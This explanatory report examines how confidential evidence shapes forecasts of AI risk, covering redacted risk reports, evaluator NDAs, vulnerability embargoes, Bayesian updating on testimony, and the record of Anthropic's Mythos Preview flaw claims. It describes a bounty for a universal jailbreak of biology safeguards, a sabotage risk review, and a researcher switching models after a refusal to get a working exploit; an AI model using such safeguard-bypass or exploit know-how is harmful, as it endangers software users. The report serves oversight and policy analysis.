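# Forecasting AI risk when the key evidence is confidential

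## What evidence about AI risk is kept confidential, and why?

Forecasting AI risk means estimating how likely AI systems are to cause serious harm, and how soon. These estimates rely on evidence about what the systems can do, how they behave and how well their makers guard them. Most of that evidence comes from the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, run the tests, keep the logs and publish part of what they find. Outside forecasters and policymakers often know that evidence exists but cannot read it.

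Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this gap "information asymmetries" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review they wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts. Developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, but they keep much of this confidential. Bengio and colleagues grant that developers can have legitimate reasons for withholding training data, such as protecting intellectual property or the model's security, but add that nondisclosure can also conceal bad practice, such as training on unlicensed work.

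Outsiders cannot easily repeat the research. A state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and Bengio and colleagues report that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than any public model, so even a thorough test of every public model would miss the most capable systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and recommended that policymakers "trust but verify". How much anyone can verify depends largely on what kind of evidence is missing.

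### What stays hidden

The most familiar case is software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. Researchers who find one usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the product's maker first and keep the details under embargo until there is a fix or a deadline passes. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. On its Frontier Red Team blog, the company withheld the details of more than 99% of them because they were still unpatched.

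Outside evaluators who test unreleased models usually agree to keep information confidential, often by signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, had access in early 2026 to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. At the strict end, only the researchers on an evaluation may know whose model they are testing, and even among themselves they use an animal codename for it, such as "playful-panda". METR warns its staff that even confirming that they don't have access to a model reveals information.

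The results of red-teaming (testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm) are even more sensitive when they concern biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first vetted tester to find a single prompt that bypassed the model's safeguards on all five of its biology questions. An NDA covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2026) continued the scheme for GPT-5.6 on the same condition. The size of the prize is public, but OpenAI decides whether to announce that someone has won it.

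Developers also publish documents with passages removed. The table of contents of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]". The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that the company's August report left out an entire incident.

The August report also disclosed a model that the public cannot test. Anthropic calls it Model 2, uses it heavily for coding and generating data, and has no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Few measurements of the model are public. It scores about 1.5 points above Mythos 5, the company's next most capable model, on Anthropic's own capability index, with wide error bars, and The Next Web noted that it had not been through the full set of pre-release tests. Some of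 what outsiders would like to know is unknown even to Anthropic, which said it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer register gains in capability.

Governments also hold confidential evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that data about chemical and biological risks is often classified, particularly when it concerns states' use of AI. Specific examples are hard to name because the existence of a classified assessment can also be secret.

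### Why developers withhold it

Outsiders accept the safety of third parties more easily than any other reason for secrecy. Publishing an unpatched flaw, or a prompt that gets biological instructions out of a model, helps attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* makes the same point about safeguards: criminals and state actors already misuse AI systems, so developers may publish less about how their defences work to avoid helping readers break them.

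Much of the rest is trade secrets. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reviews the facts a company might reveal about the models it runs in house. For instance, disclosing the share of computing power that goes to internal models would help outsiders judge how fast the company is automating its own research, but it would also expose the company's strategy and might push rivals to speed up.

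The law restricts disclosure too. According to Bengio and colleagues, a study of how much an AI system helps people make a weapon may breach national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often measure how much the system helps with harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones. Export controls and contracts with other firms also limit disclosure.

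Reputation is harder to identify from outside as a reason for confidentiality, because companies seldom cite it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rulebook for managing catastrophic risk, lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as grounds for redaction. The list is expressly open-ended, but it does not include reputation. Charnock and colleagues openly acknowledge that a company that admits to letting its models work with little human oversight may attract attention from the public and regulators. They concede that no form of confidential reporting fully removes that worry.

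A fact can fall under several of these headings, so the company can cite the most respectable one. Outsiders occasionally get to check the stated reason. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic let METR read an unredacted report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organisations that use it. The public version had five redactions, four labelled intellectual property and one labelled public safety. METR found that one of the four passages labelled intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive, and thought that Anthropic could have published some of another passage with little downside. It judged that disclosing all five passages would not have told the public much more about the risk.

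That is reassuring about five passages in one document, but the omission of the incident from the August report is a reason for concern. Anthropic had asked an instance of Mythos 5, with access to internal documents and messages, to review the draft. Its review ranked the incident among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended, and argued that the report could have included an abstracted account. Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but still left the incident out.

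### Who gets to read it

Access to confidential evidence within an AI developer is wide but not universal. Anthropic states in one of its risk reports that its technical employees can generally read the passages it removed from the public version. But its scaling policy allows some redactions in the version that goes to all staff with ordinary clearance. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, receive the underlying report.

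Contracted testers and reviewers see what the developer agrees to show them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations (2026)* describes a range of access, from minimal, where a tester gets a high-level description of the training data and a list of excluded topics, to comprehensive, where the tester gets a detailed breakdown of the datasets with examples. More information makes an evaluation more accurate but increases the risk of leaks. METR's access for the Opus 4.6 review was fairly generous, since Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of its questions in private.

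Government institutes get some of the same material. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, non-public versions of their safety filters to attack. California's law SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Other sharing is voluntary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* quotes one developer as saying it will "aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public.

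Business partners may know things that legislators do not. In the month after Mythos Preview was announced, about 50 organisations used it to look for flaws in software they build or run. The office of US Representative Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully answered its questions about three security incidents. Among other things, the office wanted to know which models and what period the company's review of 141,006 test runs had covered.

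The public gets the least access, through summaries and redacted versions. It also loses the forecasts of people who have read the full material. METR lists betting on public prediction markets, on topics where staff may have inside knowledge, as one of the easy ways to leak information. A market price for an AI milestone may therefore leave out the views of the people best placed to forecast it.

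### Updating on evidence, seen and unseen

A forecaster in this position needs a few tools from probability theory. Probability here means degree of belief: to give a claim 20% is to be as confident in it as in drawing a red ball from an urn where 20 balls in 100 are red. Bayes' rule governs how that number should change when new evidence comes in. It is simplest with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

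*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, however striking the observation is.

Suppose a house buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that the walls are damp, or odds of 1 to 4. A moisture meter reads high in 90% of damp houses and 15% of dry ones, so a high reading has a likelihood ratio of 90/15, or 6. It raises the odds to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. A low reading occurs in 10% of damp houses and 85% of dry ones, so its likelihood ratio is about 0.12, and it lowers the probability to roughly 3%.

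A buyer who can read the meter has verifiable evidence, meaning evidence that others can check once they see it. If the seller instead reports that a surveyor got a low reading but keeps the survey private, the buyer has only testimony, a statement that evidence exists and what it shows. The strength of that testimony depends on how often sellers of dry and damp houses would make such a statement. If 95% of those with dry houses would do so, and 60% of those with damp ones, the ratio is 60/95, or about 0.63. The buyer's probability of damp then falls from 20% to about 14%, well above the 3% it would be if she had seen the low reading herself. Even if this seller is honest, the statement is weaker evidence because so many sellers of damp houses would make it too.

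Honest testimony can also be mistaken. In February 2026 Anthropic said there was a very low risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons. In August it retroactively raised that rating to low, The Next Web reported. It had discovered that its blocking filters for biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models, across some 133 million exchanges. Readers of the February report could not have caught this, and the company had not considered those platforms a source of risk.

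One forecast says little about whether a person handles such evidence well, but a long run of them does. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events that he or she rates at 70% come true, and likewise at every other level. Calibration alone is a modest achievement, since anyone who gives each day of the year the average chance of rain will have it. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards telling the wet days from the dry. For *N* yes-or-no questions it is the average squared gap between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

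*Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²*

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. People also have no reason to misstate their beliefs, because someone who believes an event has probability *q* but announces *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

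### When the secrecy ends

A forecast can't be given a Brier score until the outcome is known, and confidentiality can keep the outcome secret. For embargoed vulnerabilities, the wait is usually short. The industry's standard disclosure deadline is 90 days, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. A forecaster who hears that a company has found thousands of serious flaws can predict how many are real and expect to check at least part of that prediction within months.

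Secrecy about a forthcoming model also tends to end, though at no fixed date, because anyone can test the model once the company releases it. Charnock and colleagues would set time limits on more secrets. They suggest that a developer immediately tell auditors and regulators which family of models an internal system belongs to, and tell the public after a short delay.

Much of the rest is confidential with no end date. The disclosure term of OpenAI's biology programme gives none. Anthropic's redaction rules commit it to disclosing that each redaction exists and to aiming for a brief justification, but they set no time for restoring the text. Model 2 may never face an outside test that the public can see. Forecasters can still adjust their beliefs in response to claims about such things, but they may never learn whether they did so correctly, and a developer whose claims were accurate has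 no sure way to prove it later. Anthropic promises a new risk report every three to six months, but that promise does not require it to release the evidence behind the previous one.

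## How do embargoes on software flaws work, and how long do they hide evidence?

Evidence about a software flaw often stays hidden for longer than the embargo itself, because the embargo period usually starts only when the finder tells the software's maker, which can be months after finding the flaw.

### From discovery to publication

Anthropic's programme for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, follows the usual sequence. A model first produces a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or hypothesis about a vulnerability. Somebody then has to reproduce the flaw by making it occur again on a separate copy of the program. People do this far more slowly than models find candidates. Three Anthropic researchers each confirmed the first flaw that the company reported in the Firefox browser, and by the time they had filed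 the report, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

The flaw then gets a severity rating, from low to critical. The finder, an outside security firm and the project's maintainers (the people who look after its code) may each rate it differently. Anthropic (2026) reports on its disclosure dashboard that outside firms gave exactly the same rating as Claude in 88% of 1,868 cases. But maintainers often apply rules specific to their project, so one project's maintainers may call a flaw critical when another's would call it low.

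The finder then sends the maintainers a private report, ideally with a suggested fix. The maintainers write and test a patch, release it, and may publish an advisory, which is a notice of what was wrong and which versions to replace. An advisory often comes with a CVE record, a public, numbered entry for the flaw. Full technical details usually come last. These details are the most useful part for forecasting what AI can do, because a CVE record shows that a flaw existed but contains little information about how hard it was to find.

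Maintainers have to work in secret until the patch is out. According to *Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026), they cannot put the fix in the project's public code, run the usual automated tests on it there, or ask volunteers to review it. They also have to remember who knows what about each flaw. Bressers thinks most leaks happen because someone forgot a step.

Flaws that affect several products are harder still. Jericho (2026) explains in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* that the makers have to agree on a common date, because a fix for one product can reveal the flaw in another that has no fix yet.

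### Where the 90-day clock comes from

In the 1990s many researchers believed that software makers ignored private reports of flaws, so they posted everything they knew on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, founded in 1993. This practice, called full disclosure, put pressure on makers and let users protect themselves, but it gave attackers the same information. Makers wanted researchers to wait for a fix, which would have let the makers decide how long researchers waited.

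The compromise was to set a deadline for how long a flaw could be kept secret. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between people who find flaws and software makers, adopted a 45-day limit in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, began with 90 days in 2014. Its strict enforcement started a quarrel with Microsoft in 2015, which Tech Brew recalled when Anthropic's findings brought the 90-day rule back into the news.

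According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the convention is to publish a flaw's details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released sooner. The 90-day deadline pushes the maker to fix the flaw quickly, and the 45-day delay gives users time to install the patch before attackers can read how the flaw works. Anthropic acknowledges that the wait makes published vulnerabilities a "lagging indicator" of what its models can do.

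A case from 2008 shows how such an embargo works. Early that year Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. An attacker could have used it to send people to false websites. On March 31, experts from the companies and groups that made the affected software met in secret at Microsoft. They released their fixes together on July 8, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw until he gave the details in a talk on August 6. Some experts suspected him of exaggerating, and a few changed their minds after he briefed them in private. On July 21 the researcher Halvar Flake published a guess that was largely right, and a security firm that Kaminsky had briefed accidentally posted the rest. The public therefore knew for 13 days that a serious flaw existed without knowing the details, which came out 16 days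 earlier than planned.

In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) found the same factors, plus AI, in a group of flaws disclosed in October 2026. Moussouris expects many more disclosures involving several software makers, because AI-assisted researchers are now auditing the same foundational code.

### What the companies promise now

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Google's Project Zero publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after it notifies the software's maker, whether or not a fix exists. It plans to cut this period to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. If attackers are already using a flaw, the limit is seven days. Project Zero may make exceptions where publication is likely to cause very widespread harm, but it has made only five in 12 years.

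This policy dates from November 2026. Until then, Project Zero gave makers up to 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 days to install the fix. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that the extra month had become pointless because attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. As a side effect, the details of quickly fixed flaws now stay secret for longer. If a flaw is fixed on day 14, its details come out on day 90 instead of around day 44. This will change in 2028, when the 30-day limit will make such flaws public sooner than the old rule did.

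Soon after Google's Project Zero notifies a maker of a flaw, it also publishes the maker's name, the product and the date of the report, but not what the flaw is. An outsider can then count the reports on each product and work out the day each report's details should appear.

Anthropic is changing its rules too. For flaws it reports before January 1, 2027, it keeps the 90-day deadline and the 45-day wait after a patch. For later reports, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the deadline to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, and cuts the wait to 30 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if the maker is progressing toward a fix, and unspecified adjustments if the fix is exceptionally complex. Like Google, Anthropic aims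 for seven days when attackers are already using a flaw.

Anthropic and Google reveal different details during an embargo. Before contacting the maintainers, Anthropic publishes only a date and a hash commitment, a fingerprint of the written finding that lets readers check later whether it was altered. After sending the report, it adds the status, severity ratings and date of discovery. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes. Until then, readers can see how many serious flaws Anthropic says it has reported, but not whose software they are in.

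In June 2025, OpenAI published a policy for flaws it finds in other people's software. The policy leaves the disclosure timeline open-ended by default, which helps maintainers but gives outsiders no date on which to expect the evidence.

Suppose Anthropic reports a serious flaw on December 1, 2026. If a fix takes two weeks, the average Anthropic gave in May for high- and critical-severity flaws found by its Mythos Preview model, full details are due around January 29, 2027. If nobody fixes the flaw, they are due on March 1. If Project Zero had reported it, details would be due on March 1 in both cases. Now suppose Anthropic reports a similar flaw on January 4, under the new rules. If it is fixed two weeks later, full details are due around February 17. If it isn't fixed, they are due on February 3, two weeks earlier than with the fix.

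These dates are less firm than they look. VulnCheck, a security company, pointed out that Anthropic's earlier policy appeared to contradict itself about when details come out. In the new text, one sentence still calls for sharing details once a patch is released, and another calls for waiting. They are compatible if the first means a brief notice and the second a full analysis, but the policy doesn't define the difference.

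Anthropic has also missed its own deadlines. Nearly three weeks after Anthropic's dashboard launched, VulnCheck counted 10 findings that were still unpublished after the 90-day limit, and another 168 that would reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic confirmed that some reports of high- and critical-severity flaws were overdue and gave the software's maintainers 30 more days. A forecaster who had assumed that every finding would be published by day 90 would have been wrong, and might have mistaken a late disclosure for a false claim.

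### Why advisories trail discovery

The longest delays can come before a flaw is reported, because no disclosure deadline applies until then. Anthropic sends many of its candidate flaws to six outside security firms, and says this human review is the step that limits how fast it can report flaws. The company and these firms have also confirmed many flaws that they have not yet had the capacity to report. Evidence of unreported flaws can stay hidden for as long as the backlog lasts.

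After that, the maintainers are the bottleneck. Many are volunteers, and by May several had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity. Some asked it to slow down. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage, is quoted in Willison (2026) as saying that the project received about 20 security reports through the code-hosting site GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three-quarters of them contained something that needed attention. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), written from the position of a coordinator for large open-source projects whose embargoes last at most 90 days, describes their processes as "bursting at the seams". Silvanovich says that Google's Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year.

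Craig-Wood said that GitHub also takes longer to assign CVE numbers now, three or four weeks instead of two or three days, so rclone has to release fixes with the number marked as pending. People who count CVE records to measure what AI has found therefore see flaws weeks after maintainers fixed them.

Some fixes never get an advisory. In May, Anthropic knew of patches for 75 of the high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported, and 65 of these had public advisories. It thought it was probably undercounting the patches, because it has to use Claude to search for those released without an announcement. There was still a backlog on November 2, when Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws of all severities that it had reported. A missing advisory is therefore fairly weak evidence that a claimed flaw was not real.

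Some maintainers have responded by keeping fewer flaws secret. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, now asks people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, as ordinary bugs. Bressers thinks other projects should do something similar, arguing that embargoes made sense when researchers reported a few hundred vulnerabilities a year, but that there are now a few hundred new CVE records a day. Bressers admits that the benefits are speculative and that public reports will cause new problems, especially at first.

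### How AI agents weaken embargoes

In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had to fix a flaw in cohttp, a library for building web software in the programming language OCaml. It could expose files that a web server was supposed to keep private. The trading firm Jane Street had found the flaw with Anthropic's Claude Fable model and reported it privately the week before. After discussing possible fixes, Madhavapeddy posted one publicly so that other developers could review it. Such a review normally takes a few days, with a release within a week or two. But within about ten minutes, someone was probing his website for the same kind of flaw (Madhavapeddy 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). He released the fix on August 22.

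Madhavapeddy concluded that automated systems were watching public code. That is plausible, but the probes alone are not strong evidence, because scanners routinely try this type of attack on web servers. Comparing the number of probes with that on an ordinary day would show how unusual they were. His own experiment is more persuasive. Before studying the patch in detail, he gave an AI agent the affected code and a rough idea of the problem. Claude Fable refused to help, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an openly available Chinese model. It found several related flaws, and his agent produced a working attack on a test server in under a minute.

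From this, Madhavapeddy argues that embargoes no longer delay attackers much. Embargoes protect users by keeping the details of a flaw secret, but an agent can work out those details from a hint, such as a question on a mailing list or an odd change to the code. He cites a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities with their public descriptions and only 7% without them. The gap shows how much protection secrecy gave in 2024, but he worries that a vague rumour is now as useful to an agent as a full description was then.

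He also notes that the first attack came an average of about 63 days after the patch in 2018–19, but now comes seven days before it. Attackers who strike before a patch exists may have found the flaw independently, so this change doesn't show that embargoes leak.

Independent discovery is a separate problem for embargoes. It has always happened, as Jericho points out, but many people now ask similar models to examine the same code. Lang (2026) reported in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, part of a mailing-list discussion in April, that Red Hat, which sells and supports a version of Linux, was seeing several groups use AI to find the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Anthropic gives the rising rate of rediscovery as a reason for its shorter deadlines. Silvanovich agrees with Madhavapeddy about how quickly attacks follow a patch, and calls an interval of zero "a reasonable,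 though imperfect, model of attacker behavior".

Fox (2026) defends coordinated disclosure on Red Hat's blog in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, arguing that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) explains that this process is needed because, after a flaw is found, experts still have to confirm it, judge its real impact, write a reliable fix and tell the people who run the software what to do.

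That coordination has failed in three recent cases. Red Hat complained that the researchers who disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in the core of Linux, told the Linux developers but not the companies that distribute Linux to customers. A leak forced the discoverer of another flaw, Dirty Frag, to publish before anyone had a patch. In November, *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) described a security company that published about six hours early, before the maker had released its fix.

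Madhavapeddy and Red Hat disagree less than they seem to. He doubts that secrecy still protects users, while Red Hat is mostly defending the joint work done during the embargo, which could also be done faster. Google and Anthropic have chosen a middle course by keeping the private report but shortening the wait. This will let forecasters check claims sooner. But maintainers who already struggle with 90 days will have as few as 30, and more flaws may become public before anyone has fixed them.

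If a rumour is enough for an attacker to find a flaw, the notices that help forecasters during an embargo also carry some risk. Google's early notices name the product. That tells an agent very little about where to look in a browser with millions of lines of code, but it could be a useful hint for a library as small as cohttp. Anthropic's entries leave out the project and the type of flaw, which gives attackers less to work with but also leaves forecasters with almost nothing to check until the embargo ends.

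## What happened when Anthropic reported thousands of flaws it could not show?

By December 2026 the oldest of these embargoes had expired, so outsiders could check some of Anthropic's April claims about Claude Mythos Preview against what came out later. These claims are easier to test than most claims about hidden evidence because Anthropic put them in writing, gave numbers for some of them and kept publishing counts for months afterwards.

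### April: three flaws in public, thousands in private

On April 7 Anthropic announced the model and said it did not plan to make it generally available, instead limiting access to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. The same day, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, or previously unknown flaws, in every major operating system and web browser. They said that over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, and that these included thousands of high or critical severity.

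Anthropic described three flaws in detail. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. An attacker could report a piece with a number so far out of range that OpenBSD's arithmetic wrapped around. OpenBSD would then delete the only gap on its list and try to attach a new one to the deleted entry, which crashed the machine. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on about a thousand searches of OpenBSD's code, which also produced several dozen other findings.

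Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to use in an attack. The most serious of the three was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server running its file-sharing service. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview found this flaw and wrote a working exploit for it with no human help after the initial request.

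Any programmer could check these three flaws, since the code and the fixes were public. But Anthropic had picked them, and it could have shown three real flaws even if most of its other reports were false alarms. The evidence about the rest came from a sample of 198 reports that outside contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if those rates held, Anthropic had over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. Outsiders could not see the 198 reports or learn how Anthropic had chosen them.

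They could not repeat the most striking experiment either. Anthropic had asked its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn known flaws in Firefox into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test used a stripped-down Firefox without the sandbox that normally contains an attack. Carlini and colleagues disclosed this limitation and also reported that, after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had not managed to exploit any of the flaws it found there from a remote machine. A company that only wanted to impress would probably have left out that failure, so its inclusion is a modest reason to trust the other results.

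In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay republished on Schneier on Security on April 17, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie called the examples a "highlight reel" and asked how often the model had flagged sound code as vulnerable. Agreement about severity does not measure that rate. They noted that in tests of similar models, those that caught nearly every real flaw also reported plausible but nonexistent ones in code that had already been fixed. They also noted that AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws, had replicated many of Anthropic's examples with smaller public models.

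Some of Schneier's readers went further. One argued that there was no evidence for the claims because there was no flood of patches for critical CVEs. That was a weak argument ten days after the announcement, because with a 90-day disclosure deadline there would have been no flood yet even if every claim was true. Another suggested that most of the flaws might be in toy projects abandoned a decade ago, which was a better objection because later disclosures could test it. A third, Ray Dillinger, mostly believed Anthropic and thought that if it was exaggerating, somebody would match its description within a year anyway.

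### May: the first counts

The curl project was among the first to publish a full account of what the model had found in its code. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026), curl's founder and lead developer, wrote on May 11 that the report on curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of review, he and the rest of curl's security team accepted only one as a vulnerability, and rated it low severity. Three of the others were false positives about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities. Stenberg found these well explained, with barely any false positives, but earlier AI tools had led to more fixes.

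On May 22 Anthropic published its first totals. The model had flagged 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and estimated that the total would reach nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws even if the model found nothing more.

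These counts partly answered Schneier and Lie. Roughly one in ten of the assessed findings was a false alarm, which is low. But somebody had chosen which findings to assess, and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reported a warning from Echo, a software supply chain company, that the assessed findings were probably not a random sample. No outside firm had looked at 21,119 of the candidates.

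Echo also examined the 27 findings that had CVE records by then. Mythos Preview had rated eight of them critical, but the maintainers and independent scorers kept that rating for only one. In Temporal Server, a program that coordinates automated jobs, the model described an attacker taking control of other customers' work. Temporal's maintainers gave the flaw 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Help Net Security observed that such conditions are hard to identify from source code.

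The results from Project Glasswing's partners were more favourable. Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. An outsider could check Mozilla's figure more easily than Cloudflare's, because Firefox's code is public. The partners were not neutral, since they had received free use of the model, but they had little reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in their own products.

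The UK AI Security Institute had less of a stake in the result. It tests models on simulated company networks, where an agent must carry out a long, multi-step attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulations. This was the best independent evidence available in May, although it concerned network attacks rather than the thousands of unseen flaws.

### June: a leap in exploits, and two models with one name

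In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguishes finding a flaw from developing an exploit for it, two skills that Anthropic had praised together.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single score and drew a straight line through the results of models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), meaning that on the earlier trend a model this good would have appeared 7 months later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months). Much of the jump came from four sources: the UK institute's simulations, a benchmark that Anthropic ran itself, and two academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, whose development Anthropic had supported. That support makes the academic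 results less independent than they look, though it does not make them wrong.

Epoch AI also cleared up a confusion that had misled people on both sides. Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal checkpoint (a copy saved before the model was finished) and the much stronger version that Glasswing partners received in April. Some outside testers had used the early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. People who concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special were therefore right about the version in those tests, but not about the one Anthropic was describing. Many of the benchmarks then in use added to the confusion because they were nearly saturated, so two models of quite different ability could both score close to the maximum. Interpreting a test result for an unreleased model therefore requires knowing which version the testers had.

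It was harder to tell whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 large organisations. In April the count was 142% above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI was paying for a similar effort. More searching finds more flaws even if the model is no better. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give an old model and a new one the same budget and code.

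According to Epoch AI, an internal Anthropic test came closest to this. It asks a model to find flaws in open-source programs and counts a crash as the lowest level of success. Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, a public model. The gain is real but modest, and outsiders cannot rerun the test. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. Echo's figures cast some doubt on the claim of better judgement.

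### June to November: curl keeps finding more

Epoch AI had used curl as evidence that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. It reasoned that other AI tools had scanned curl before Mythos Preview and had apparently left it little to find. Later that month, curl's developers showed that many flaws remained. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reported that a community effort, begun after Mythos Preview found its single flaw, had found 18 more, four of medium severity and 14 low. One dated from March 2001, so it was certainly in curl when Mythos Preview scanned it. AISLE (2026) took credit for six of the 18.

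The same thing happened in August. Fort, in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, quotes Stenberg's August 24 post saying that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Within days AISLE had found six more vulnerabilities. Fort's article is on AISLE's own site and advertises its product, but Stenberg (2026) broadly supports its account. *A curl audit by Aisle* credits the company with 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other group or person has found in curl.

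In October curl published 24 vulnerabilities with a single release (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*). One was rated high severity, a rating curl had given only twice since 2021. The flaw let the program keep using memory after freeing it, and *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) called it one of the worst in curl in a long time. Researchers proved that an attacker could use it to run code on someone else's machine, though only if the victim had a long run of bad luck.

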